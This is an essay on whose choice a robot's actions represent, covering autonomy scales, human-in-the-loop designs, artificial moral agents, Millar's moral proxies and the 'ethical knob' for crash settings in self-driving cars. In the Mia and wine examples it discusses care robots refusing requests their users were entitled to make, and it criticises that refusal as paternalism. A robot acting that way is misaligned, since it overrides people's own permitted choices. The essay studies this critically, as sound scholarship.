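# Whose Choice Is It When a Robot Decides? User Settings, Remote Control and Humans in the Loop

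## What a robot decides and what its user decides

Robots that work among people, such as household assistants and self-driving cars, take instructions that leave most of the job unspecified. A passenger names a destination, and the car's software chooses the lanes and when to brake. Engineers call this robot autonomy, meaning a robot's ability to select its actions in response to its surroundings without real-time human input. Philosophers also write about personal autonomy, which is a person's ability to govern their life by their own values and aims. A robot that acts on someone's behalf involves both, and it is often hard to say whose choice a particular movement was.

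Suppose a woman who cannot walk is reading in her chair and asks her household robot for a cup of tea. As the robot brings the tea back, a cat runs out in front of it while a child stands nearby. The robot can brake hard, which may spill hot tea over the floor, or swerve, which takes it closer to the child. *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, by the philosopher Paul Formosa (2021), has the original story, in which a woman called Sally wants tea with her novel and her robot has to cross the room without spilling it or stepping on the cat's tail. The running cat and the child are additions.

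Even this short errand contains several decisions. On a plausible design they divide like this:

| Decision | Who or what settles it | When |
|---|---|---|
| To have tea now | The user | When she asks |
| The robot's top speed, and a lower limit near people | The manufacturer's engineers | At design |
| The route from the kitchen to the chair | The robot's planning software | During the trip |
| The speed at which it passes this child | The software, within the engineers' limit | When the sensors detect the child |
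| Braking or swerving for this cat | The software, perhaps under a general rule about animals | In the moment after the cat appears |

The user made one of these decisions. She did not consider the others and probably could not have listed them. The engineers set the speed limits without knowing anything about her home. Nobody had considered this particular combination of cat, child and cup of tea before the robot was moving.

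### Robot autonomy and personal autonomy

On Formosa's account, a robot is more autonomous if it responds to a wider range of inputs and can act in a wider range of conditions without live human input. *Making Moral Machines* (Formosa and Ryan, 2021) describes two machines with no autonomy. One follows a single route that its programmers fixed beforehand, and the other needs a person to make every decision by remote control as it runs. A self-driving car that can drive many routes and respond to traffic counts as autonomous, and so does the tea robot.

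Researchers have often ranked these degrees on a single scale. Beer and colleagues defined ten levels, listed in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), that run from manual control through shared control and decision support to full automation. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of robots that use large language models (the technology behind chatbots), still places them on one scale from teleoperation (direct human control from a distance) through semi-autonomy to full autonomy. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, object to any single scale. They point out that a machine that reasons well can have no permission to act, while a weak one can have very broad permissions, so "more autonomous" may describe quite different changes.

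In *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) reviewed 500 papers to see how their field uses the word "autonomy". In 238 papers it was only a label, as in "autonomous vehicle". Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and in 178 of those it meant the absence of a human operator while the robot runs. Kim and colleagues think this hides real differences, and they distinguish six forms of autonomy. The right-hand column applies these forms to the tea robot.

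| Form | What it measures | The tea robot |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | How far human operators stay out of the robot's running | High: nobody steers it |
| Intentional | How far the robot acts towards a goal that it represents internally | High: it heads for the chair and does not just wander |
| Shared | How far a human and the robot both direct the action on purpose | Low: the user reads while it works |
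| Non-deterministic | How much of its behaviour nobody specified before it started running | Fairly high: the route was open, the speed limits were not |
| Cognitive | How far it reasons, makes decisions and learns | Some: it has to tell a cat from a cushion |
| Physical | How far it can move and act, including on its own power supply | Considerable: it moves about the home |

On older scales, human and robot involvement usually add up to a fixed total, so 90% human means 10% robot. Kim and colleagues treat the two as independent, so both can be high, as in a swarm of drones under a human commander, or both absent, as in a robot that drifts about with no operator and no goal.

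The autonomy of persons is a much richer notion, and philosophers disagree about what it requires. Formosa sorts their theories into two groups. In procedural theories, autonomy depends on how someone came to act. Harry Frankfurt, for example, held that a person acts autonomously when they act on desires they want to have. Substantive theories also require that the person act on the right values. In both groups, the person must usually also have certain skills, such as reflecting critically on their values, and those values must be their own rather than the product of manipulation or oppression. A person also needs worthwhile options. Joseph Raz imagined a man stuck in a pit who lacks autonomy because he can choose only when to eat, sleep or scratch his ear.

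Formosa argues that a robot can gain autonomy without its user losing any, and he gives the tea errand as an example. Before she had the robot, Sally could not choose to drink tea while she read. Now she can, partly because the robot can cross the room by itself. The result changes when a user hands over an important decision. If a robot picked a child's school, Formosa argues, the parent would lose some autonomy, even if the parent had agreed to the arrangement and the robot picked well.

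The resulting rough rule, to hand over trivial decisions and keep important ones, is hard to apply because the same decision can be trivial on one trip and important on another. How the robot gets around an obstacle rarely matters much, but when the obstacle is a cat and the free space is next to a child, it may matter more than anything else that happens that day, and the user has no way to identify that trip in advance.

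### Users, operators and bystanders

The user is the person the robot acts for. An operator controls, advises or supervises the robot. One person can be both, but the operator may also be a company employee in another city. Zhu and Cai distinguish users and operators from each other and from the people the robot's actions affect. The child in the example gave the robot no instructions and has no control over it, yet could be harmed most by a bad swerve.

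*Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes four household robots that differ in who is in charge. One acts autonomously on the manufacturer's program, and another acts autonomously on tasks the user has taught it by demonstration. A hired professional steers the third by remote control, and the user steers the fourth. The researchers asked 21 people to rate how much in control they would feel with each robot on a five-point scale. In their statistical model of the answers, autonomous operation lowered the rating by about 0.9 points and the involvement of a third party lowered it by about 2.0. The two together lowered it by about 1.9, since their effects overlap. Participants therefore expected to feel about as little in control of the manufacturer's autonomous robot as of the one steered by a hired professional, and considerably more in control of the autonomous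 robot they had taught.

The survey was small, all the participants were between 18 and 34, and nearly all had some college education. They were imagining robots from a video and short descriptions. People can also feel in control without having made the decision. Still, the answers give some reason to ask whose decisions shape an autonomous robot's behaviour, as well as how autonomous it is.

### Token decisions and type decisions

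As Wetzel recounts in *Type/token distinction* (1998), the philosopher C. S. Peirce introduced the words "type" and "token" and illustrated them with the word "the". It can be counted as a single word of English, which is the type, or as the many copies on a printed page, which are its tokens.

Decisions can likewise be tokens or types. A token decision is made for one occasion, such as braking for this cat now. A type decision settles how to handle a class of situations, such as always braking for animals. The engineers' speed limits are type decisions. The user's request for tea is a token decision, though she could also make a type decision by telling the robot to bring tea every afternoon at four.

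People can make a type decision years before any token of it comes up, and without picturing the particular case, so the decision leaves gaps. The rule "Always brake for animals" does not settle whether the grey shape on the floor is an animal, or whether the rule still holds when a sudden stop would throw hot tea towards a child. The engineers can add a rule for hot drinks and children, but another combination they did not foresee will turn up.

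Kim and colleagues acknowledge that even in their category of non-deterministic autonomy, a robot's programming still determines what it does in a given context, however adaptable the robot is. When a decision arises "on the spot", no person considered the occasion beforehand, but the outcome still depends on what people designed. Much of the disagreement over whose decision it was is about which of these two facts matters more.

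### In, on and out of the loop

A common way to describe a person's part in a robot's decisions is to ask where the person stands relative to the decision "loop". Formosa defines three positions. In the loop, a human must decide, and the robot waits until someone does. On the loop, a human may decide, but the robot acts by itself if nobody steps in. Out of the loop, no human can decide. His illustration is a single robot with three functions:

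- It gives advice about which clothes to buy, but only when the user asks for it. She is in the loop.
- It calls the emergency services if it registers that she has fallen, unless she tells it not to within 10 seconds. She is on the loop.
- It sends its location to the manufacturer at regular intervals, and she cannot switch this off. She is out of the loop.

The emergency call shows how much the middle position depends on circumstances. A user who has only knelt to look for a slipper can cancel the call, but an unconscious user cannot, and the robot treats her silence as permission, which is presumably what she would want. With location tracking, the user has no say on any occasion, but the manufacturer's staff made the type decision that the robot would report its location before she bought it. Calling her "out of the loop" describes her part in each token decision and leaves open who made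 the type decision behind them.

The time available often determines which position is feasible. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) reserves the in-the-loop arrangement for actions slow enough that a human can evaluate each recommendation before approving it. Putting the human on the loop suits cases where human decisions may come too late, and leaving the human out may suit cases where regular communication is impossible. Formosa and Ryan similarly point out that when a self-driving car brakes in an emergency, there is not enough time to bring a human into the loop.

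Each of these labels can apply to some of a robot's functions and not to others. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) summarises the classification of automation levels in which Parasuraman and colleagues argued that the right level depends on the particular function rather than the whole system. The user of the tea robot, for example, is in the loop for starting the errand, which happens only when she asks, but out of the loop for every step within it, including the route, the speed and the response to the cat.

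The designers could instead make the robot ask before it leaves the kitchen, which would put her in the loop for one more step. They could also give her a stop button, which would put her on the loop for all its movements, as long as she watched the robot instead of reading her book. Even then, she might have less influence than her formal position suggests, because people tend to rely too much on what an automated system recommends or does, which is known as automation bias.

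### The question

When the cat runs out, no human makes the token decision to brake. The user decided to have tea, the engineers decided on speed limits and perhaps on a rule about animals, and the software turned these decisions into a movement of the wheels. Can the decision to brake still be the user's, although she did not make it? If not, must a human make it?

Whether a decision was the user's is a separate question from whether a person should have to approve it. Someone might hold that the braking was in no sense the user's decision and see nothing wrong with that, as long as the robot brakes well. Someone else might accept that it was her decision, because the robot was running her errand, and still want a person to approve any movement that could hurt a child. Whether a robot stands in for its user at all is also open to dispute. *How should artificial agents make risky choices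 on our behalf* (2021), from the London School of Economics, describes the view that self-driving cars are moral proxies for their users, making morally significant decisions on their behalf, but adds that this is not the only way to see them.

There are four main answers to whose choice it is when a robot decides. The first is that the choice is the robot's own, at least if the robot is an artificial moral agent, a machine built to reason about moral considerations without real-time human input. The second is that the user can choose in advance through the robot's settings, which fits the philosopher Jason Millar's view that some hard decisions belong to users and not to designers. The third is that the user can choose as the situation unfolds, by steering the robot remotely. The fourth is that the choice belongs to the designers who write the robot's rules and the regulators who decide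 which rules they may write.

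## Whether an autonomous robot makes choices of its own

Two people who disagree about whether the tea robot chose to brake may mean different things by "chose". One may mean that the robot could have braked or swerved, and its software selected braking. The other may be asking whether the robot is a moral agent, one that weighed the harm to the cat against the danger of hot tea near a child. A further claim is that people could rightly blame the robot if the tea scalded the child. One of these claims can be true without the others. A robot vacuum cleaner selects a path round a chair leg without weighing anything moral, and people might still have no good reason to blame a robot that did weigh harms.

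The term "moral agent" adds to the confusion because writers define it differently. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, calls something a moral agent only if it can be responsible for what it does. He calls animals and children, which act but lack the capacities for responsibility, "minimal agents". Formosa and Ryan require only that the machine make its own ethical judgments and act on them, whether or not anyone could blame it. The same robot can therefore be a moral agent in one article and not in the other, even when both describe it in the same way.

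### Why some robots might need moral skills

Formosa and Ryan start from a scale devised by the philosopher James Moor. Something like a kettle is at the bottom, since it can burn people but does not act in any meaningful sense. A cash machine is an implicit ethical agent because its programmers made it pay out the right amount, but nothing in it represents honesty. An explicit ethical agent represents moral rules or values and uses them to work out what to do. A full ethical agent would also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Formosa and Ryan's argument mostly concerns explicit agents, which need not be conscious.

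Formosa and Ryan's example is a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash. It counts the pedestrians in each lane and steers into the lane with fewer, because it is programmed to maximise total happiness. They think engineers could probably already build a very crude version, whether or not anyone should. By the same standard, a tea robot that brakes for animals under a fixed rule is an implicit agent. If it estimated how badly each movement might hurt the cat and the child, and compared the two, it would be an explicit agent. Someone watching from the chair might see the same movement from either robot.

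They do not think that every machine that can hurt people needs moral skills. A toaster only has to be safe. Their argument applies where safety does not settle what to do, and they describe three kinds of case:

- Doing nothing allows harm. A safe robot will not push anyone into a river, but it will not try to pull them out either.
- One person's safety conflicts with another's, as when a robotic triage nurse has too little medicine for everyone.
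- Safety conflicts with another value. A robot built only for safety might try to make a patient take their medicine every time, even when the patient has decided to refuse it.

For the case of a patient who refuses medicine, they point to EthEl, a system by the machine ethicists Susan and Michael Anderson that weighs possible harm against respect for the patient's autonomy.

The argument's second condition is that passing the judgment to a human would be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate. Emergency braking meets this condition. Formosa and Ryan add that a driver with a split second to react would act on instinct, while a computer might have time to take moral considerations into account and so might act better. When this condition isn't met, they accept keeping a human in the loop, as with Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and warns the operator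 of a likely heart attack. They think people may also want a human in the loop for weapons designed to kill. They say a systematic account of when to leave humans out still needs to be developed.

An artificial moral agent can still depend on its user's choices. The definition excludes human input at the time of the judgment but not before it, so a robot that applied its user's own ranking of cats, carpets and visitors would qualify. Formosa and Ryan treat whether users, manufacturers or regulators should choose the ethical settings as a question about how to build these machines, which allows for moral proxies of the kind Millar describes. They do not examine remote control as another way to keep the choice with the user.

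The emergency argument rules out a human decision in the moment, but it is less clear that the robot must therefore reason about morality. An engineer could have decided years earlier that the robot should always brake in a straight line. Formosa and Ryan's best answer is that following a fixed rule will sometimes cause serious harm in a situation nobody foresaw, and that a robot able to compare harms could depart from the rule. How useful this ability is depends on how often such situations arise and how well the robot compares harms.

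### Whether safe robots would be enough

Formosa and Ryan were replying to van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), who argued in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* that machine ethicists had given no good reason to build such machines. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins set aside whether anyone could build them. Their central distinction is between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is often in morally charged situations. Its trainers make sure it is safe and reliable, and nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Similarly, a robot that carries hot tea past a child is in a morally charged situation, but it does not follow that the robot should be the one to weigh the child against the cat.

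Their alternative is ordinary safety engineering. Lift doors have sensors, lawn mowers have guards, and people keep chainsaws out of daycare centres. Even an unpredictable machine can be harmless in the right surroundings. AlphaGo's designers could not tell which move it would make next, but all it could do was play Go. Robbins later called this approach "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, works inside a closed box where it cannot hit anyone. The tea robot might have a low top speed and carry a cup with a tight lid. The lid would let it brake hard without spilling the tea, so most of the conflict between the cat and the child would disappear without any moral reasoning.

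Formosa and Ryan reply that people cannot envelop everything. Confining self-driving cars to special zones would leave everyone elsewhere exposed to the risks of human driving, and an animal could still get into a zone. This seems right, but safety engineering still removes many of the conflicts that moral reasoning would otherwise have to resolve. The case for artificial moral agents rests on the conflicts that remain, and there may be few of those on a tea errand.

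The other reasons van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject concern trust, moral knowledge and misuse. They find it inconsistent to say both that robots need moral skills because robots are unpredictable and that people will trust them more for having those skills. They doubt that machines could be better moral reasoners than humans, because this assumes that people know a standard of moral truth well enough to program it. They also worry that people who hand over moral decisions will lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan answer that the machine only has to improve on a person's instinctive swerve, which requires no theory of moral truth. They add that people would still have plenty of moral decisions to practise on, but they do take the loss of skill seriously where robots provide care.

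*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects replies from eight researchers who disagree a good deal with one another. One of them, Fabio Fossa, challenges the distinction between situations and roles. He argues that if a task requires moral agency when a person does it, automating the task also hands the moral part to the machine. A waiter who carries tea past a toddler does exercise some judgment. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could answer that engineers exercise this judgment beforehand, when they set the robot's speed limit and choose the lid. The disagreement is then about whether designers can make all the moral judgments in advance. Fossa's argument is stronger when the robot's surroundings are more varied.

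Other contributors defend more limited views. Ben Byford repeats the point about speed. Adam Poulsen would let care robots make ethical decisions only in predetermined situations, and mainly so that they can adapt their care to each patient's values. The Andersons would keep humans in the loop where people disagree about the ethics. Elsewhere they want machines to make ethical decisions and act on them, but want the people who designed and built the machine to be blamed for any unethical behaviour. They therefore accept that a robot can be a moral agent in Formosa and Ryan's sense but deny that it can be blameworthy. Alan Winfield studies such machines as a scientific question and is sceptical about using them in the real world.

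Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine an elderly person at home who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. If the robot's task includes preventing misuse of itself, it might refuse, and the user would lose some control over their own evening. Formosa and Ryan reply that a human relative would usually fetch the drink out of respect for the person's choice, and that a robot with moral skills could do the same. Both sides want the person to decide. But a robot that fetches the wine because it judges that autonomy outweighs health has still judged the request, and it might refuse on another evening. A simpler robot would bring the wine without making that judgment, even to someone already dangerously drunk.

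Van Wynsberghe and Robbins propose a moratorium on the sale of robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, partly because the word "moral" encourages people to believe that a robot cares about them. Defenders of commercial moral machines object that rules against misleading advertising would deal with that problem, and that a ban would also stop informed adults from buying something they want. The objection works against a general ban, but it has less force where the user is a young child or a person with dementia, because a label does little to protect them.

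In 2025, Reiter, Norman and colleagues updated Formosa and Ryan's survey of the arguments in *Artificial Moral Agents*. Of ten papers published since 2017, they classed one (Formosa and Ryan's) as openly in favour of developing artificial moral agents, two as against, and seven as neutral. A single reviewer found the papers by following citations, so the count is not a representative measure of opinion in the field. More tellingly, they report that almost all existing prototypes assume the user cannot influence the output. Poulsen's robot, which adapts to its user's values, is compatible with the theory, but engineers have mostly built machines that do not adapt in this way.

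### Choosing the means without choosing the end

Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, agree with van Wynsberghe and Robbins's conclusion but think their reasons do not go deep enough. They argue that better engineering would not help, because a machine cannot act voluntarily. Aristotle held that a voluntary act originates in the agent, who knows the particulars of what they are doing. Sison and Redín take this to require a will, meaning desires of one's own, and an understanding of the act's purpose. They think a machine has neither, because its power comes from outside and it only works out the most efficient means to a goal that people have given it.

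Sison and Redín distinguish production (*poiesis*), which people judge by technique and results, from action in the full sense (*praxis*), which reflects on the person who performs it. If the tea robot slops tea into the saucer, it is a poor tea robot, but if a guest does so because he could not be bothered to carry the cup properly, his hosts learn something about him. They conclude that machines are instrumental causes, and that praise and blame go to the people behind the machines.

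They also attack the emergency argument. They argue that a self-driving car faces a crash with no human in the loop only because people decided to put such cars on the road, and that the law could forbid this or require a human. That is a fair reply to anyone who calls artificial moral agents inevitable. It traces the choice back to an earlier type decision, such as licensing the car, in which the passenger usually had no part. But it doesn't give the passenger any more time once the car is moving.

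The claim about goals faces two objections. Köhler notes that a machine learning system uses data to change its own procedure rather than following a fixed one written by a programmer. This makes it less accurate to describe the machine as carrying out instructions, although people still choose what it learns to do. The second objection is that human desires also come partly from outside, through biology and upbringing. Sison and Redín could answer that a person can understand a goal and judge whether it is good, while a machine only processes symbols. Whether that answer succeeds depends on what understanding is, and functionalists (philosophers who define mental states by their causal roles) would not accept that only living things can have it.

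On a functionalist view, being an agent is quite easy. As Köhler describes it, an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and a capacity to intervene when the two do not match. He thinks even AlphaGoZero, a program that plays Go, probably meets these requirements. The tea robot does too, since it registers a cat in its path, has the goal of getting the cup to the chair, and changes course. This supports the claim that the robot selects its actions, but it gives very little support to the claim that anyone could blame it.

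### The robot as an instrument of its user

If the robot is an instrument, its movements might count as the user's actions, much as a cut made with a knife is the action of the person holding it. Johnson and Miller, quoted by van Wynsberghe and Robbins, wanted designers to keep responsibility "tethered to humans". The computer scientist Joanna Bryson similarly argued that robots should serve their owners and that the owners are responsible for them.

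Köhler develops this view for instruments that are themselves agents. He is answering the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who compared a self-driving car and its supervisor to a child and an adult who rob a bank together. The child does most of the work, but the adult started it, could step in at any time, and is responsible. Nyholm concluded that humans and such machines act together. Köhler agrees about who is responsible but denies that they act together. Acting together requires a shared intention, as when two friends mean to go for a walk together. A passenger need only intend to use the car to get home, while the car's goal is to reach an address.

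Köhler prefers to compare robots with working animals. People ride horses and use dogs to guard property, and norms already exist for when things go wrong. A trainer must prepare the dog for its job, make sure the handler can control it, and warn buyers of the risks. A handler must not take it where it is likely to hurt bystanders. Köhler thinks stricter versions of these norms apply to robot designers, since they have much more control over their product than a breeder has over a dog. This answers much of the worry about responsibility gaps, in which a robot does harm and nobody seems to be responsible. But it does not make the robot's choice the user's. When a guard dog bites a postman, the owner may be to blame, but it would be odd to call the bite the owner's choice.

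Linking the user more closely to the movement would require a theory on which one person's action can take place in another body. Himmelreich (2018) offers one in *Agency and Embodiment*. He rejects the view that a person can perform an overt action only by moving their own biological body. Philosophers have used that view to deny that groups can act. Kirk Ludwig, for instance, relied on Donald Davidson's statement that all primitive actions are bodily movements.

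Himmelreich's counterexample is Jim, who breaks a shed window with a ball-shooting machine that he controls directly from his brain. Breaking the window would have been an action if Jim had thrown a stone, and using a different tool should not change that. Every action has an agent, and agents have mental states. The machine has none, so the agent must be Jim, although his body stayed still. Without the requirement of bodily movement, Himmelreich can describe several kinds of disembodied action. In a proxy action, someone else performs the action for the agent, as when a member acts for a group. In an extended action, the agent performs the action but only the tool moves. He presents these as possible kinds of action and does not argue that real cases exist.

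Jim decided when the machine would fire, but the woman in the chair was reading and did not know there was anything to brake for, so it is harder to call the tea robot's braking an extended action of hers. The two versions of the instrument view are also hard to combine. Himmelreich arrives at Jim by ruling out the machine because it has no mental states. If Köhler is right that robots can have states that play the role of beliefs and goals, the tea robot cannot be ruled out so quickly, and Himmelreich's argument no longer leads to the user.

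Even if a robot must be some human's proxy, that human may not be its user. In one of Nyholm's cases, a passenger uses a car to get home, while the company that makes the car monitors it and updates its software so that it drives as the company prefers. Reiter and colleagues report a similar view from Amanda Sharkey, who argues that a machine's output is never completely independent of the people who created and trained it, and that those people cannot pass their responsibility on to it. A machine can be the instrument of more than one person, so the question remains whose proxy it is.

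### Three tests on the tea errand

For any particular thing the robot does, these theories suggest asking whether the user could have changed it, whether she could have foreseen it, and whether she would endorse it. The first two questions reflect control and foresight, the usual conditions for responsibility. The third comes from theories of personal autonomy such as Frankfurt's, and it also bears on proxies. *Proxies as extending agents*, a talk abstract from the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that a person can sometimes truly act through a representative, as when someone votes on a sick colleague's behalf, and asks what the representative must do to keep the action from becoming alien to the person represented.

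The table applies the tests to four versions of the errand. The details about the woman and her robot are invented.

| What the robot does | Could she have changed it? | Could she have foreseen it? | Would she endorse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes for the cat and spills the tea | No: it was over before she looked up | Only roughly: she knew it stops for obstacles | Yes: she would rather lose the tea than hurt the cat |
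| Crawls past the child, so that the tea arrives cold | No: the manufacturer locked the speed limit | Yes: it happens every day | No: she thinks the limit is absurdly low |
| Takes a long way round because of a default setting | Yes: she could have switched it off | No: she has never heard of the setting | No: she would prefer the short way |
| Swerves towards the child to miss the cat | No | No | No |

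The tests give the same answer only for the swerve, which was not her choice in any useful sense. She might still share the blame if she had sent the robot, carrying an open cup, through a room of toddlers against the manufacturer's advice, because people can be responsible for things they did not choose.

Braking for the cat passes the endorsement test but fails the test of change. Her approval is not enough to make the braking hers. If a neighbour had picked up the cat, she would have approved of that too, but it would still have been the neighbour's act. It is more plausible that the robot was acting for her, because it was on her errand, but its makers might have given it the same rule even if she had hated cats.

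The cold tea is harder to classify. She dislikes the speed limit and cannot change it, but she knows about it and sends the robot anyway. Sison and Redín have a category for such cases, which they illustrate with Aristotle's example of people in a shipwreck who throw their possessions overboard to survive, though nobody would want to do so for its own sake. They likewise hold a passenger indirectly responsible for a crash if he climbed into the back seat of a self-driving car on a busy highway and ignored all precautions. The cold tea is the woman's choice in this weaker sense, because she accepts it in order to have tea brought to her. How much her acceptance matters depends on her alternatives, which may be poor if she cannot walk to the kitchen.

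The test of change is most misleading in the case of the long way round. The user could have changed the route but didn't know it. If being able to change it were enough to make the choice hers, a manufacturer could turn any of its own decisions into the user's by adding a switch to a menu that users never open.

No single test is sufficient, then, and requiring all three is too strict for token decisions. The woman could not foresee and alter every turn of the wheels and still have time for her novel. Requiring all three is more reasonable for type decisions. Before the errand, she could learn that her robot brakes for animals even when carrying a full cup, have the means to change that rule, and decide to keep it. The robot would still select the moment and force of the braking, but putting the cat before the tea would be her decision.

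## Users who choose in advance through settings

On one view, a token decision belongs to the user whenever it applies a type decision that the user made. If the woman has told her robot to put cats before tea, then it is her choice when the robot brakes for a cat a month later. People think this way about standing orders at a bank. A tenant who sets one up pays her rent every month, even if she is asleep when the bank moves the money, and nobody would say the bank chose to pay it.

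If this is right, a robot can be highly autonomous and still act on its user's choices. It needs a personal ethics setting, which is a control that lets the user choose how the robot weighs moral considerations. But avoiding a cat is much less predictable than paying rent.

### Robots as moral proxies

In *Proxy Prudence*, Millar suggests two questions for working out who is responsible when a robot does harm: on whose behalf was it acting, and on whose behalf should it have been acting? Neither question requires the robot to have a mind. In *Technology as Moral Proxy* (2015), he says designers only need to treat a device as if it were a moral proxy.

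Millar takes the idea from medicine, where a relative often decides for a patient who cannot. Courts in Canada and the United States expect the relative to choose what the patient would have chosen. An ideal proxy therefore makes no decisions and only passes on the patient's wishes. People find this hard. In one Canadian case, the parents of a severely disabled seven-year-old refused a routine operation to unblock a shunt that drained fluid from his brain, because they thought it would only prolong his suffering. The dispute was partly about whether they could separate their own interests from his, and the court ruled against them. Millar suggests that a well-designed device might come closer to the ideal than a person, because bias and emotion would not interfere.

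Millar's main example is an implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart when its rhythm becomes dangerous. Jane, a fictional patient based on real accounts, has one that has saved her life, though each shock felt like a kick from a horse. Years later she is dying of cancer and wants it switched off so that it will not shock her as she dies. In the version in *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making* (2016), her medical team agrees not to restart her heart, but the physician in charge of the device refuses to deactivate it on the grounds that this would amount to assisted suicide. If the device stays on, it will try to revive her against her wishes. Whether to switch it off is therefore a moral decision, and Millar thinks Jane should make it.

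Physicians used to make such decisions for their patients, and often lied to them in the process. People now call this paternalism, and informed consent has largely replaced it. Millar lists four conditions for such consent:

- The patient is capable of understanding what the decision implies.
- She decides voluntarily, without undue pressure.
- She has a reasonably full set of options.
- Her consent is ongoing, so she can change her mind at any time.

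He wants designers to meet the same conditions when a device's settings answer a moral question for its user. *The heart of the matter* (2019) uses another fictional heart patient. It also applies informed consent to technology design, and adds the medical concept of decisional capacity.

The best precedent for letting a robot act on a setting is medical consent, which patients don't have to give for every act. Millar points out that once a patient in intensive care has agreed to a course of treatment, a nurse can choose and give the drugs without asking each time, as long as this falls within the normal standard of care. The patient has made a type decision, and the nurse makes the token decisions under it. If the course of treatment changes, someone has to ask the patient again.

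Millar then extends the argument to cars. Steve is riding in a self-driving car towards a narrow tunnel when a child trips and falls in the road. The car cannot stop, so it must either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill Steve. If engineers have programmed the car to protect Steve, it acts as their proxy, even though he might feel obliged to risk his own life for a child. Millar thinks the decision should be Steve's, because his life is at risk, not the manufacturer's. In his view, the engineers are paternalistic even if Steve would have made the same choice, because they left him out of the decision.

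The child makes this case very different from Jane's. The risk to Steve's life is a good reason to prefer his decision to the manufacturer's, but the child's life is at risk too, and the child can't choose a setting. In his 2016 article, Millar asks designers to consider all "moral users", people whose moral situation a technology changes, such as Jane's partner, and the child seems to qualify. Medical consent also normally permits risks to the person who gives it, so it supports Steve's right to give up his own life much better than his right to have the car hit someone else.

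The argument is stronger when a setting mostly affects the person who chose it. Millar describes Mia, an alcoholic recovering at home from a broken pelvis and arm, whose care robot refuses to bring her more alcohol once she passes a limit in its safety programming. The manufacturer would probably consider this a sensible precaution against liability, but Millar sees interference in a decision Mia could have carried out herself if she could walk to the cupboard.

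An online poll offers some evidence that people share Millar's suspicion of designers. He reports that 77% of participants in the poll, run by the Open Roboethics initiative, said engineers did not have the moral authority to decide the tunnel case. But participants were almost evenly split over whether users or policymakers should decide instead, so the poll gives less support to his view that users should. Such polls also attract people already interested in robots.

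### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, describe what a personal ethics setting might look like in a self-driving car. Their knob applies to crashes in which every option harms someone, and it has three positions:

- **Altruist:** other people's lives count for more than the passenger's, so the car always sacrifices its passenger to save them.
- **Impartial:** every life counts equally, so the car minimises the number of deaths. If the numbers are equal, it follows a default or chooses at random.
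- **Egoist:** the passenger's life counts for more, so the car always saves its passenger.

These positions require the car to predict with certainty who will die. On a real road it can only estimate probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob that turns continuously. Its position sets the weight on the passenger's life, a number *x* between 0 and 1, and anyone else's life has a weight of 1 − *x*. At 0.6, the passenger counts for one and a half times as much as a stranger. For each course of action, the car multiplies the weight on the life at risk by the probability of death to get the "expected disutility", then takes the course with the lower figure.

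Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car with one passenger. If the car swerves, the passenger has a 50% chance of dying and the pedestrian is safe. If it goes straight, the pedestrian has a 70% chance of dying and the passenger is safe. The probabilities and the egoist and impartial weights come from Contissa and colleagues; the altruist weights are added here.

| Knob position | Weight on passenger | Weight on pedestrian | Disutility of swerving | Disutility of going straight on | What the car does |
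|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | Swerves |
| Impartial | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | Swerves |
| Egoist | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | Goes straight on |

The car goes straight on if the passenger's life counts for more than 1.4 times the pedestrian's, because 0.7 is 1.4 times 0.5. This happens when the knob is above about 0.583, so the car swerves at 0.58 and goes straight on at 0.59. A passenger who set the knob to 0.59 rather than 0.58 is unlikely to have meant anything by the difference.

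The passenger chose the weights, but the result also depends on probabilities that the passenger never sees, estimated by a system that the manufacturer's engineers built. If the software had put the pedestrian's risk at 80%, the figure for going straight on would have been 0.32, and the same egoist setting would have made the car swerve.

Whoever writes the software also has to choose a formula for comparing risks. Contissa and colleagues discuss a car that can either go straight, with a 90% risk of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 60% risk of killing each of three passers-by. Adding up the risks gives 0.9 expected deaths for going straight and 1.8 for swerving, so the car should go straight. Derek Leben has proposed a different rule, based on John Rawls's political philosophy, under which the car protects whoever would be worst off. The highest individual risk is 90% if the car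 goes straight and 60% if it swerves, so under this rule it should swerve. Contissa and colleagues find this counterintuitive. They argue that someone who did not know which of the four people they would be should prefer that the car go straight, because their chance of dying would be 22.5% instead of 45%. The passenger's life is not at risk in this example, so the knob has no effect on which rule the car follows.

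The argument for the knob is mainly legal. Many legal systems have a defence of necessity, which can excuse someone who harms another person to escape a serious danger. According to Contissa and colleagues, the defence usually requires that the danger is present, that the person did not cause it and cannot otherwise avoid it, and that the harm is proportionate. Their lecture slides on the knob give the example of two climbers on a fraying rope that will not hold them both. If the upper climber cuts the lower one loose, one person dies instead of two.

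Suppose a car must either hit several pedestrians or swerve and kill its only occupant. Contissa and colleagues argue that a human driver who stays on course can plead necessity, because he is saving his own life. A programmer who chose the same response in advance could not, because she was never in danger, and they think no legal system would allow her to choose the deaths of many people over the death of one. A passenger who set the knob to egoist was in danger, so the defence might cover him too. He might still have to pay compensation, and his insurance would presumably cost more.

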